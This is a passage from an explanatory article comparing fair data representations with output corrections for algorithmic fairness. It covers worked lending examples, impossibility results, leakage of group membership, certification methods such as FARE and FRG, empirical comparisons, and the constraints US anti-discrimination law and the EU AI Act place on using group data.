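where ε is the tolerance. Finding the weights looks like a huge problem, since the direct formulation has more than n² unknowns for n records. Xiong and colleagues reduce it to one with at most 2 × (number of groups) × (number of outcomes) unknowns, which is eight for two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, however large the dataset is. They report that models trained on the reweighted data compare well with those from earlier pre-processing methods in both fairness and accuracy.

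FairWASP has a practical advantage over the transformations because it changes only the training data. New applicants keep their original features, and nobody needs to know their group. But the independence argument doesn't apply to FairWASP, since its condition equalises outcomes between groups and lets the features differ. In the running example, the scoring company's corrected decisions already approve 60% of each group, so FairWASP would leave the data unchanged by giving every record a weight of 1. A lender that trained a model on those decisions using only X could therefore still have the full 40-point gap.

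## Where do fair data representations fail?

If the transformed features are independent of the group, any model that uses only those features satisfies demographic parity in the population for which the data owner built the transformation. In practice, populations change, users add their own data, and some users need a different kind of fairness. The transformed features may also still carry information about the group.

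### When the applicants change

In the one-feature example, the maps moved group A (mean 10, standard deviation 2) and group B (mean 6, standard deviation 4) to a common mean of 8 and standard deviation of 3. Suppose a bank uses the same maps at a branch where group A's mean is 12 and nothing else differs. The map for group A now produces a mean of 8 + 3/2 × (12 − 10) = 11, while group B's mean stays at 8.

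The table shows the approval rates of a lender that approves everyone above 8, assuming normal distributions. It also includes a branch where group A's mean is 8.

| Group A's original mean | Original feature (A, B) | Gap | Transformed feature (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (as before) | 84%, 31% | 53 points, favouring A | 50%, 50% | 0 |
| 12 | 98%, 31% | 67 points, favouring A | 84%, 50% | 34 points, favouring A |
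| 8 | 50%, 31% | 19 points, favouring A | 16%, 50% | 34 points, favouring B |

The old maps still halve the gap at the branch with a mean of 12. At the branch with a mean of 8, the groups start closer together, so the old maps overshoot, much as an outdated output correction does on a fairer model.

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee parity in every population. Any representation that isn't the same for everybody allows at least one model that gives people different answers. That model must approve some people in one group and reject some in the other. In a population made up only of those people, the groups' approval rates differ by 100 percentage points.

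This result is less damaging to fair representations than it sounds, because the proof uses an extreme population. The argument also applies to any fixed decision rule, including one with an output correction, so it gives no reason to prefer correcting outputs. When the population changes less, Farokhi's total variation distance still limits the harm. At the branch with a mean of 12, the distance between the groups' transformed features is 0.38, so no model's gap there can exceed 38 points.

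One of the paper's practical examples is also weaker than its proof. A designer builds a representation from 10,000 people in one group and 20,000 in the other, and a bank branch then receives 80 applications from the first group and 37 from the second. Parity compares the approval rates within each group, so it breaks when the features of the people within a group change, not when only the group sizes change. A better example in the paper is two job openings that need similar skills but attract different applicants.

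The data owner can repair the representation by refitting group A's map so that a mean of 12 becomes 8. If the target distribution stays the same, the lender's existing model satisfies parity again without retraining. Refitting the map requires a sample of the branch's applicants with their groups, as refitting an output correction does. But the owner has to know that the branch exists, and a dataset's publisher may never learn who uses it.

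### Equalized odds for more than one task

One representation can provide demographic parity for any task, but equalized odds depends on the true outcome, which differs between tasks. Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan, 60% of each group would pay rent on time, and the two outcomes are unrelated within each group. If a representation allows perfect predictions of loan repayment, a lender that uses them satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors. But a landlord who used the same predictions to choose tenants would accept 80% of the applicants in group A who would pay rent on time and only 40% of those in group B.

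Lechner and colleagues prove that no representation that allows perfect predictions for two different tasks can guarantee equalized odds for both, unless the two groups have equal success rates on each task.

To see why, divide people into four types: those who would pay both the loan and the rent, only the loan, only the rent, or neither. A guarantee for every model has to cover the perfect loan predictor when somebody uses it to choose tenants, and the perfect rent predictor when somebody uses it to choose borrowers. Equalized odds then requires three ratios to be the same in both groups:

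- "both" to "only the rent", among people who would pay the rent
- "only the loan" to "neither", among people who wouldn't pay the rent
- "both" to "only the loan", among people who would repay the loan

Together these ratios determine the whole mix of types. Both groups must therefore have the same mix, and so the same success rates. (The theorem overlooks a harmless exception, which is a pair of exactly opposite tasks, such as predicting repayment and predicting default.)

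How much this matters depends on who uses the data. Lechner and colleagues distinguish malicious users, who want to discriminate, from users who only want accuracy. A landlord who wanted accuracy would use the perfect rent predictor, which makes no errors in either group. The theorem rules out protection against malicious or careless users, but it has little bearing on users who only want accuracy.

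Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, reply that approximate guarantees are possible even when the data owner doesn't know the tasks, provided the population stays the same. They describe a representation by two numbers between 0 and 1:

- α is the total variation distance between the two groups' representations. A small α means that the representation says little about the group.
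- β is 1 minus the total variation distance between people with good outcomes and people with bad ones. A small β means that the representation predicts the outcome well.

If both are zero, every model satisfies parity and equalized odds, along with three measures related to calibration. Otherwise,

unfairness ≤ C × (the larger of α and β)

where C depends on the measure of fairness, the group sizes and the groups' success rates. A linear programme finds the exact worst case. The guarantee covers whichever tasks the representation turns out to predict well. For the rest, Shen and colleagues argue that nobody is likely to deploy such inaccurate predictions, which is close to Xu and Strohmer's defence of their own method and has the same weakness.

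When success rates differ between groups, α and β can't both be zero. Suppose again that 80% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, that the groups are equally large, and that α is zero. A lender that gives equal weight to accuracy on repayers and on defaulters does best by approving 40% of each group, all of whom would repay. It then approves everyone in group B who would repay but only half of those in group A. The true positive rates differ by 50 percentage points, even though the representation satisfies parity perfectly.

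In experiments by Shen and colleagues, the results were fairer than the guarantees required. On American census records, with sex as the sensitive attribute, their representation reduced the gap in approval rates from 17.7 to 2.9 points and the gap in true positive rates from 9.6 to 3.8, compared with a representation built without regard to fairness. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high earners and on low earners, fell from 81.1% to 68.1%. Yet the calculated limit on the gap in true positive rates was 100 points, the largest gap possible, so it guaranteed nothing. On pictures of simple objects, where the sensitive attribute was colour and was unrelated to the task, the limits were 11 to 34 points and the measured gaps were 0.4 to 1.2.

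They also built a representation of faces from one collection of photographs and tested it on another, predicting attributes they had not considered when building it. The gap in true positive rates between men and women fell for nine of the ten attributes they highlight. For glasses it fell from 24.0 to 8.6 points, but for moustaches it rose slightly, from 47.6 to 48.3. The results also suggest that some of the benefit can survive a change of population.

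### Fair columns that reveal the group together

Two columns of data can each be independent of the group and still identify everyone's group when the columns are joined. Suppose two organisations each publish a column of zeros and ones about the same people, U from the first and V from the second.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| U = 0, V = 0 | 50% | 0% |
| U = 1, V = 1 | 50% | 0% |
| U = 0, V = 1 | 0% | 50% |
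| U = 1, V = 0 | 0% | 50% |

U and V are each 1 for half of the people in each group, so any model that uses only one of them satisfies parity. But the two values match for everyone in group A and differ for everyone in group B. If Z is coded as 0 for group A and 1 for group B, it equals the exclusive-or of U and V, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. A lender that approved everyone whose values match would approve all of group A and none of group B.

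Each organisation could test its own column honestly and find nothing wrong. Lechner and colleagues use the same pattern in a population of eight people to show that two features can each guarantee equalized odds on their own but allow the greatest possible unfairness when combined. They also prove that when users want only accuracy, adding the same feature can increase or reduce unfairness, depending on which other features they use. An auditor therefore can't certify a column as fair without knowing what users will combine it with.

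Publishing the same column twice at different strengths also creates a leak. In the one-feature example, a value of 12 in group A became 11.5 after a halfway correction and 11 after a full one. Anyone with both versions can calculate the original value:

2 × 11.5 − 11 = 12

If they also know the maps, they can tell that the person is in group A, because group B's map would have turned 12 into 12.5. The two maps give the same result only for an original value of 14, so the two versions reveal nearly everyone's group. A data owner that offers users a choice of strengths should consider whether those users might share their copies.

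The remedy for separately published columns, as for other combined inputs, is to transform them together. Every new column then requires a new transformation.

### Losing more accuracy than fairness requires

Suppose that in both groups, people with U = 1 repay and people with U = 0 don't. A lender that used U alone would make perfect predictions and satisfy parity. The data owner, who doesn't know what the lender wants to predict, transforms U and V together.

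The barycenter method pairs records from group A with records from group B and moves each pair to its midpoint. It can pair people with the same U, which leaves U intact and turns every V into ½, or people with the same V, which leaves V intact and turns every U into ½, so that the data contain no information about repayment. Both options move the data by the same amount, so nothing in a method that ignores the task favours the pairing that preserves U.

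In a more general argument, Sohn and colleagues measure dependence with the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation, the strongest correlation that any function of the data can have with any function of the sensitive attribute Z. It is zero only when the data and Z are independent. A prediction calculated from the data can never depend on Z more than the data do, so making all the data independent of Z is at least as strict as making the predictions independent. If the owner limits how much the data may change, the transformation can use part of that limit on columns that don't affect the prediction. The argument doesn't show how much accuracy is lost in a particular case.

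*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) presents a proof that, when the test data come from the same population as the training data, a fair representation can't remove sensitive information that ordinary training would have used without reducing performance. This is unsurprising, since ordinary training uses whatever improves its predictions. Output corrections for parity have a similar effect when the groups' outcomes differ, so the result is a reason to expect some loss of performance from fairness methods in general, not an argument specifically against changing the data.

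Sohn and colleagues propose to tailor the transformation to one task. The data owner trains the transformation together with a neural network that performs the task, and aims to minimise

prediction error + λ × dependence of the predictions on Z

where λ sets the importance of fairness, and fixed limits control how far the features and outcomes may move. In each round, the network learns from the current version of the transformed data without any fairness penalty. A second network estimates how strongly the predictions depend on Z. The transformation then changes to reduce both terms. At the end, the owner distributes the transformed data, and users train their own models on it.

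The users' models should become fairer too, by at least the improvement in the owner's network after several deductions. The deductions are larger if a user's model makes different predictions from the owner's network, or if the transformation moved the data a long way. The proof also assumes that the owner's network is flexible enough to imitate the user's model, and that a small change in the inputs never makes a model's output jump (a Lipschitz condition). Tree-based models such as random forests may not meet the Lipschitz condition, because they split people at sharp cut-offs.

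In tests on three sets of census records with five types of model, the method generally balanced accuracy and parity slightly better than four earlier ways of changing the data. Its results varied less between models than those of its main rival, but about as much as those of methods that ignore the task. Leaving out gradient boosting, which is built from decision trees, generally made the results more consistent, as the Lipschitz condition would suggest.

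They also tested the method on photographs of celebrities. In one task, the transformation made some women smile less and some men smile more. The share of men that the owner's network classified as smiling rose from 39.7% to 42.7%, and the share of women fell from 53.1% to 51.1%.

Another task was to predict blond hair while aiming for equalized odds. A smaller network had an unfairness score of about 0.11 when trained on the altered photographs, compared with 0.34 when trained on the originals. Its AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.97. An earlier method, which altered photographs to suit an already trained model, made that model fairer but did not help the smaller network.

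The improved transformation is less general. Xu and Strohmer's transformation is meant to work for any model, while a task-tailored one has guarantees only for one outcome and a restricted set of models. In experiments by Sohn and colleagues, training the model itself with a fairness penalty still gave a slightly better balance of accuracy and fairness, but a data owner can't impose that penalty on other people's models.

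### The data holder still needs everyone's group

Xu and Strohmer's maps require each applicant's group, and so does the method of Sohn and colleagues. Yet Xu and Strohmer object to output corrections because these require access to sensitive information throughout the learning and decision process, which makes leaks more likely. Sohn and colleagues also acknowledge that converting new data could be difficult when users don't have access to the transformation.

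A lender could solve this by having applicants send their details to the data holder, which would look up each person's group and return only the transformed features. This improves privacy if one trusted body holds the group labels instead of many lenders, and the lenders never see the original details.

Errors in the group labels can also create a gap in approval rates. Suppose a member of group B has a value of 10. The transformed value should be 11, but it is 8 if the data holder records that person as a member of group A. Now suppose the data holder mislabels a random tenth of group B in this way, and the lender approves everyone with a transformed value above 8. Group B's approval rate falls from 50% to 46.6%, which creates a gap of 3.4 points.

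Some representations require each person's group only while the owner builds them. To make this possible, Shen and colleagues exclude the group from the inputs to their transformation. In the running example, this would mean discarding X. Their results on faces show that richer data allow more useful information to be kept, but the transformation then has to hide each person's group without having it as an input.

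### When the representation still contains the group

Many researchers build fair representations with neural networks trained to hide the sensitive attribute, then test them by training another model to predict it. Even if that model fails, the representation may still contain information about the attribute. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warned that users might recover the attribute with models more powerful than those used to hide it.

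Without a fairness measure, models could predict a person's sex from Shen and colleagues' face representation with a balanced accuracy of about 97%. After one was applied, balanced accuracy depended heavily on which model made the prediction. If a user approves everyone the model classifies as male, the approval rates of men and women differ by 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, as shown in the last column.

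| Model used to guess sex | Balanced accuracy | Gap a user could create |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 52.6% | 5 points |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 29 points |
| Seven-layer neural network | 74.5% | 49 points |
| Support vector machine | 75.7% | 51 points |

An auditor who tried only logistic regression would conclude that the representation was almost fair. Shen and colleagues also rely on such tests for their numerical guarantees, because they estimate α from the success of a particular neural network. A stronger network could show that the true α is larger.

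Other methods leaked more of the sensitive attribute. *MMD-B-Fair* (2022) reports that classifiers recovered it with 100% accuracy from representations built by two earlier methods, FCRL and LAFTR, even when training put heavy weight on hiding it.

*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger search, with 225,000 model fits and another 110,000 using AutoML, software that automatically tries many kinds of models and settings. It concludes that deterministic, unquantized methods have serious problems removing sensitive information. A deterministic method always turns the same record into the same output, and an unquantized one doesn't round that output to a limited set of values. Such a method can place the two groups very close together while keeping almost every record distinct, so a sufficiently powerful model may still separate them. Adding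 noise or rounding can make records from different groups identical.

Accuracy can also fail to show that a representation reveals a person's group. Researchers often compare a model's accuracy at guessing the group with the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. If 80% of people are in group A, a model might correctly rank most members of group B as more likely than members of group A to be in B, yet still guess A for everyone. Its accuracy would be 80%, the same as with no information, but its AUC would be above chance because AUC measures the ranking. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022) found that the apparent gains in hiding the attribute were very small when measured by AUC.

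A certificate avoids the need to try every possible model. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision tree to divide people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. A user's model then can't distinguish between people in the same cell, so the largest possible gap between groups depends only on how each group is spread over the cells.

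Suppose three cells contain 50%, 30% and 20% of group A, and 40%, 30% and 30% of group B. A model that approves only the first cell favours group A by 10 percentage points, and one that approves only the third favours group B by the same amount. No rule produces a larger gap. The data owner knows these shares only from a sample, so FARE adds a margin for sampling error and reports a limit on the gap that holds with 95% confidence.

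In one test on health records, a neural network trained on the representation had a gap of 26.2 points, below the certified limit of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the original network, but all stayed below the limit. FARE's best accuracy was at most 1.5 percentage points below that of models trained on the original data, and building the representation took seconds.

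A certificate can be valid but too loose to be useful. Jovanović and colleagues used FARE's representations for five new tasks on the health records. When they looked for models with a measured gap of at most 5 points, the certified limits for those representations were between 12 and 57 points. For models with a measured gap of at most 20 points, the limits were between 48 and 73. A larger sample reduces the margin for sampling error, but it doesn't remove the group differences that the cells still reveal. The limit also applies only to the population the sample came from, so a branch with different applicants would need a new certificate.

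Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the data owner choose the limit and the confidence level in advance. Their method, FRG, works in four steps:

1. Divide the data into two parts, and use one part to build a candidate representation.
2. On the same part, train an adversary, a model that tries to guess the group from the representation.
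3. Run the adversary on the other part, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the gap between groups in its guesses.
4. Release the representation if the result is within the chosen limit. Otherwise report "No Solution Found".

The option to report no solution is useful because a small sample may not support a strict guarantee. But FRG's guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, and in practice FRG can only train an approximation. The face experiment had the same weakness, since a stronger model found much more than a weaker one. FARE avoids that assumption by counting people in cells, but its representation is coarser. Luo and colleagues considered mathematical limits that don't rely on an adversary, but found them too loose to preserve useful predictions.

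FRG kept unfairness within the chosen limits with the required probability in tests on three datasets, each with two or three prediction tasks. Each of six competing methods either exceeded the limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately than FRG.

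## When is correcting the outputs still the better choice?

A fair data representation is most useful to a data owner who doesn't know which models other people will train. A lender that makes the final decision itself has only one model to correct and can test the results directly. Its main concern is how much each method reduces accuracy.

### Correcting the most accurate model

Many researchers have assumed that output corrections waste accuracy. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes changes to training as typically giving the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because training then optimises both together. Cruz and Hardt (2023) had already tested that assumption in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, using 11,000 models on six datasets. Five datasets came from American census surveys, with tasks such as predicting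 income or employment, and the sixth came from a survey of medical spending.

In each of 11 test scenarios, Cruz and Hardt trained four standard types of model, alone and combined with five fairness methods, two that change the data and three that change the training. They judged fairness by equalized odds, so the gap in their results is the largest difference between any two groups in true positive or false positive rates.

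Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons put output corrections at a disadvantage. Researchers usually made the correction equalise error rates exactly, while allowing rival methods a small gap. They also compared methods built on different base models, so a rival could win just because its base model was better. Cruz and Hardt solved the first problem with a linear programme that finds the best group cut-offs for any permitted gap. They addressed the second with unprocessing, which takes a model trained to be fair and sets each group's cut-offs to maximise accuracy, with no fairness condition.

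Suppose an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and a fairness-trained model is 78% accurate with a gap of 5, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the fairness-trained model's accuracy only to 80%, the ordinary model probably has the better scores. Correcting the ordinary model's outputs to a gap of 5 points should then leave it at least 78% accurate.

Cruz and Hardt unprocessed every model, picked the most accurate one without looking at fairness, and corrected its outputs to meet each permitted gap. On every dataset, the corrected model matched or beat all the others at the same gap, within the margin of error. The two methods that change the data did poorly. One of them, the representation method of Zemel and colleagues, could achieve a small gap but greatly reduced accuracy.

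Fairness methods can still be useful despite this result. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been built with a fairness method. For commuting time and employment, it was a gradient-boosting model trained on data after a pre-processing step had removed linear correlations with race. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may find better scores because they use much more computing power.

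The result has a theoretical explanation. Hardt and colleagues proved that correcting a nearly perfect predictor gives a nearly optimal fair one, and gradient boosting may come close to perfect on tables of census data. The same may not hold for images or text, which Cruz and Hardt didn't test. For numerical predictions under demographic parity, *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* similarly concludes that developers can concentrate on improving ordinary regression and correct its predictions afterwards.

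But the study has little bearing on Xu and Strohmer's main argument. In every test, one developer held the data, the model and the group labels, and made the final decision. No model's outputs went to a second organisation, and nobody trained a new model on corrected decisions or across several data holders. The study also didn't include a barycenter representation or measure demographic parity.

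Corrections that rely on random decisions are hard to copy, which matters when a model is reused. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, exact equalized odds required random decisions, but allowing a gap of 5 points made them unnecessary.

### Later tests of the same claim

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) found that combinations of group cut-offs clearly beat a method that balances accuracy and fairness during training. It attributes the difference to limitations of that method rather than to the cut-offs' use of group membership. The result supports Cruz and Hardt's claim, but only in comparison with one other method.

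Narla compared corrected models only with their uncorrected versions, so his study tests only whether cut-offs work at all. The cut-offs reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 points. When he counted only groups with at least 30 people in the test data, they reduced it in 13 of 14, and they also worked in the last case when he fitted them to records held back from training.

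One of his lending examples shows why a small gap between groups is not enough. A gradient-boosting model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Correction made the rates almost equal, but it also raised them from under 4% to about 40% in every quarter, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. The tool had chosen cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters as a group the same weight as the far larger group who repay. A lender should therefore check the approval rates as well as the difference between them.

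### Correcting without each applicant's group

Group cut-offs require every applicant's group. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, avoid this by learning a correction from the features:

corrected score = base model's score + T(x)

Here x is the person's features and T is usually a much simpler function than the base model. They choose T to minimise

average change in the scores + λ × unfairness of the corrected scores

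where λ sets the importance of fairness. Only the unfairness term requires group labels, for a sample of people. The unfairness term can use any measure that a developer could add as a penalty during training. For a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression, Ţifrea and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the same results as training with that penalty from the start. In their experiments, the two also gave similar trade-offs for neural networks.

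At its best, FRAPPÉ left error-rate gaps 32 to 53% smaller than the strongest earlier output correction tested, with little extra prediction error. It also worked well when few people had group labels, whereas training with the penalty was then hardly better than a crude method that gives randomly chosen people the favourable outcome.

FRAPPÉ still has to be refitted for each model, because the base model's scores appear in both parts of the formula. Refitting requires a new sample of scores and some group labels.

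FRAPPÉ avoids the leak that group-by-group corrections create when a lender also has the original features. Its corrected score depends only on x, so someone who already has x learns nothing more about the person's group from it. A lender with the same features can also train a model to copy the scores without knowing anyone's group. Adding another input can still bring the gap back.

FRAPPÉ needs data with more features than the one in the running example, so that T can use features related to the group. On census records, T closely followed marital status and family relationship, even among people of the same sex.

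*Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* (2025) presents another correction that doesn't use the group when making predictions. On law-school records, it reduced the largest gap that any single cut-off could create from 37.6 to 23.5 points, but raised the mean squared error from 0.055 to 0.088. The barycenter correction of Chzhen and colleagues, which does use the group, left a gap of 26.7 points but raised the error only to 0.061. On reoffending data, the new method achieved both a smaller gap and a lower error than the older ones.

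### Training a model for cheaper corrections

A developer who controls training can also prepare a model for later correction. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, combine a learned representation with group cut-offs. They aim to let a company tighten or relax its fairness requirement without retraining, for instance when official guidelines change.

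For two equally large groups, the most accurate cut-offs for a permitted parity gap are

½ + t for the favoured group, and ½ − t for the other

where the scores are probabilities and t grows as the permitted gap shrinks. Suppose exact parity requires t = 0.2, so the favoured group's cut-off is 0.7. Two of its members have a 69% and a 55% chance of repaying, and the lender rejects both. If it then permits a small gap and lowers the cut-off to 0.65, it approves the first. Its chance of being right about that person rises from 31% to 69%, a gain of 38 points. Approving the second person would gain only 10 points, and would require a cut-off below 0.55.

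Relaxing the requirement slightly therefore restores more accuracy if the people between the ordinary cut-off and the fair one have scores close to the fair one. Sakata and Fukuchi's method, GFB, trains the representation to minimise

(1 − λ) × distance of those scores from the fair cut-off + λ × prediction error

The part of the model that turns the representation into a score aims only for accuracy.

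They tested GFB on two sets of face photographs (CelebA and UTKFace), census records (Adult) and reoffending data (COMPAS). The table gives the hypervolume, which measures the combinations of accuracy and parity a method offers (higher is better). FairBayes applies the same kind of cut-offs to an ordinary model. The last column gives the better score from two methods that train a new model for each level of fairness.

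| | FairBayes | GFB | Better method that changes training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 |
| UTKFace | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.841 |

GFB did better on average than the simple correction on every dataset, but only its lead on CelebA is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The theory explains why partial corrections reduce accuracy less, but it doesn't predict the same for exact parity.

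GFB suits a company that trains its own model and expects its fairness requirement to change. Despite the name, GFB's representation is not a fair data representation in Xu and Strohmer's sense, because GFB does not make it independent of the group. Another organisation that trained a model on it would therefore have no guarantee of parity. GFB also requires each applicant's group to be known, handles only two groups, and does not yet cover equalized odds.

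### Who may hold group data and use it?

The law can rule out a correction that works well technically. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service converted scores on its general aptitude test into percentiles within each applicant's racial group, a practice called race norming. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise changing the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin in hiring and promotion.

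The barycenter correction also begins by ranking people within their own group. If a hiring model counts as an employment-related test, the ban would seem to cover that correction, as well as group cut-offs and random changes to one group's decisions. The ban doesn't apply to loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers American lenders, has no equally specific rule about scores, but it prohibits discrimination by race or sex, so group cut-offs in lending still carry a legal risk.

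European law places strict conditions on holding sensitive data. The EU's AI Act originally gave a legal basis for using such data to correct bias only to providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and only for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended that legal basis to deployers, the companies that use these systems, and let both groups rely on it for other AI systems and models. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, shows the Act applying in full in 2028.

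The new provision is Article 4a. It covers data on race or ethnic origin, religion, health and several other matters, but not sex or age. As set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, a company may use such data only where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, and must meet six conditions. Three of them matter most here:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
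- No other party receives the sensitive data or gets access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.

These conditions are easier to meet with some methods than with others. A developer can fit FRAPPÉ on a labelled sample and then delete the labels, although it will need new labels after the next change of model. Group cut-offs and transport maps require every new applicant's group, and it is unclear whether a company that uses them has ever finished correcting the bias. The second condition also means a scoring company can't simply send its group labels to a lender under this provision. The lender, as a deployer, may be able to collect its own.

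Article 4a gives permission to providers and deployers of AI systems and models, but a body that only prepares fair data representations for others may be neither. It would then need a different legal basis, such as people's consent. Even where holding the data is permitted, discrimination law determines whether a company may treat applicants differently because of it.

### Do data transformations meet the same objection?

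Transforming the data by group still treats people differently. Under the maps in the earlier one-feature example, a value of 12 becomes 11 for someone in group A and 12.5 for someone in group B. An employer that hires everyone above 12 would hire only the applicant from group B, although the two original records are identical. If the feature is a test score, the data owner has adjusted it by group before the employer sees it. Having another organisation make the adjustment does not obviously change how the law treats it.

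Some methods treat people with identical features the same way. FARE assigns everyone to a cell without using their group, FairWASP changes only the weights of the training records, and FRAPPÉ applies the same formula to everybody. These methods are further from race norming, but their developers still choose the rule to change how groups fare, and a court might object to that purpose.

### The choice in four situations

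The table assumes that the law permits each method and that the applicants resemble the people used in fitting it.

| | What an output correction guarantees | What a fair representation guarantees | Who must test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, one final decision | Parity or equalized odds for the current model | Parity for any model that uses only the new features | The owner, after a change of model or applicants |
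| A frozen purchased model | The same, until the vendor changes the model | Parity if the buyer can transform every input | The buyer, after every vendor update |
| Data released to unknown users | Nothing, as there are no outputs to correct | Parity for models that use only the released columns | The publisher before release, and users with new data or a different population |
| A chain with added inputs | Parity or equalized odds for the output it corrects | Parity if one transformation covers all the inputs | The last organisation, after any change earlier in the chain |

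An owner that makes the final decision should usually correct the outputs. This lets it choose equalized odds, which a general-purpose representation can't guarantee, and start from the most accurate model available. If several models feed into the decision, the owner can correct the final result instead of each part. A representation becomes more attractive if many teams within the company train models on the same data and only one of them is allowed to see the group labels.

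The buyer of a frozen model often has no practical alternative to correcting its outputs. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) adapts this approach to closed language models, whose weights customers can't see. It fits a simple rule to estimates of how likely each combination of group and outcome is for a given person. The buyer could instead transform the data before feeding it to the model. Parity would hold if the transformed features were fully independent of the group. But the model learned from untransformed data, so its accuracy might suffer, and parity would no longer be guaranteed if the vendor added data of its own. In either case, the buyer needs to know when the vendor updates the model.

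The case for a representation is strongest when the publisher is releasing data to unknown users. The publisher can't correct decisions that nobody has made yet, and may not be allowed to release the group labels that users would need to correct their own. Before release, the publisher should test the data with several powerful models or provide a certificate like FARE's. Users who add a column or serve a different population need a new test. Those without group labels would have to ask the publisher or an independent auditor to run it.

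When later steps in a chain add inputs, neither an upstream correction nor an upstream representation guarantees a fair final decision. Someone has to transform all the inputs together or correct the final decision, and the lender is usually better placed to correct the decision. If it can't use group labels for each decision, it could try fitting a correction like FRAPPÉ's to its final scores.

Disclosure would make this testing easier. Raman and colleagues want providers to name their customers and study how their design choices affect fairness, and deployers to run their own tests and disclose how people use their systems. They prefer gathering information to setting fixed targets, such as an 80% ratio of selection rates, because the supplier of a general-purpose model can't foresee its uses. They also want tests to cover the decisions people make with a model's help as well as its outputs.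 In a lending chain, that means testing final approvals as well as the score.

A supplier of corrected scores should state the fairness definition, the groups and population it used, the model version and whether any decisions are random. It should also announce updates before they take effect, but keep the transport maps private, since they can reveal people's original scores or groups. Raman and colleagues warn that transparency can cause harm if it reveals sensitive information, and doesn't ensure that anyone will act on what they learn.

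Responsibility is hard to assign even with good disclosure. Hopkins and colleagues observe that AI supply chains lack the modular structure that would help companies isolate and correct a failure. They also distinguish between stopping a harm, repairing it, compensating for it and preventing it. A lender that finds a large gap can stop using the score immediately, but repairing past decisions requires records of who applied and which groups they belonged to. Suppliers and lenders could agree in their contracts who keeps those records, who pays for new tests and who compensates rejected applicants.
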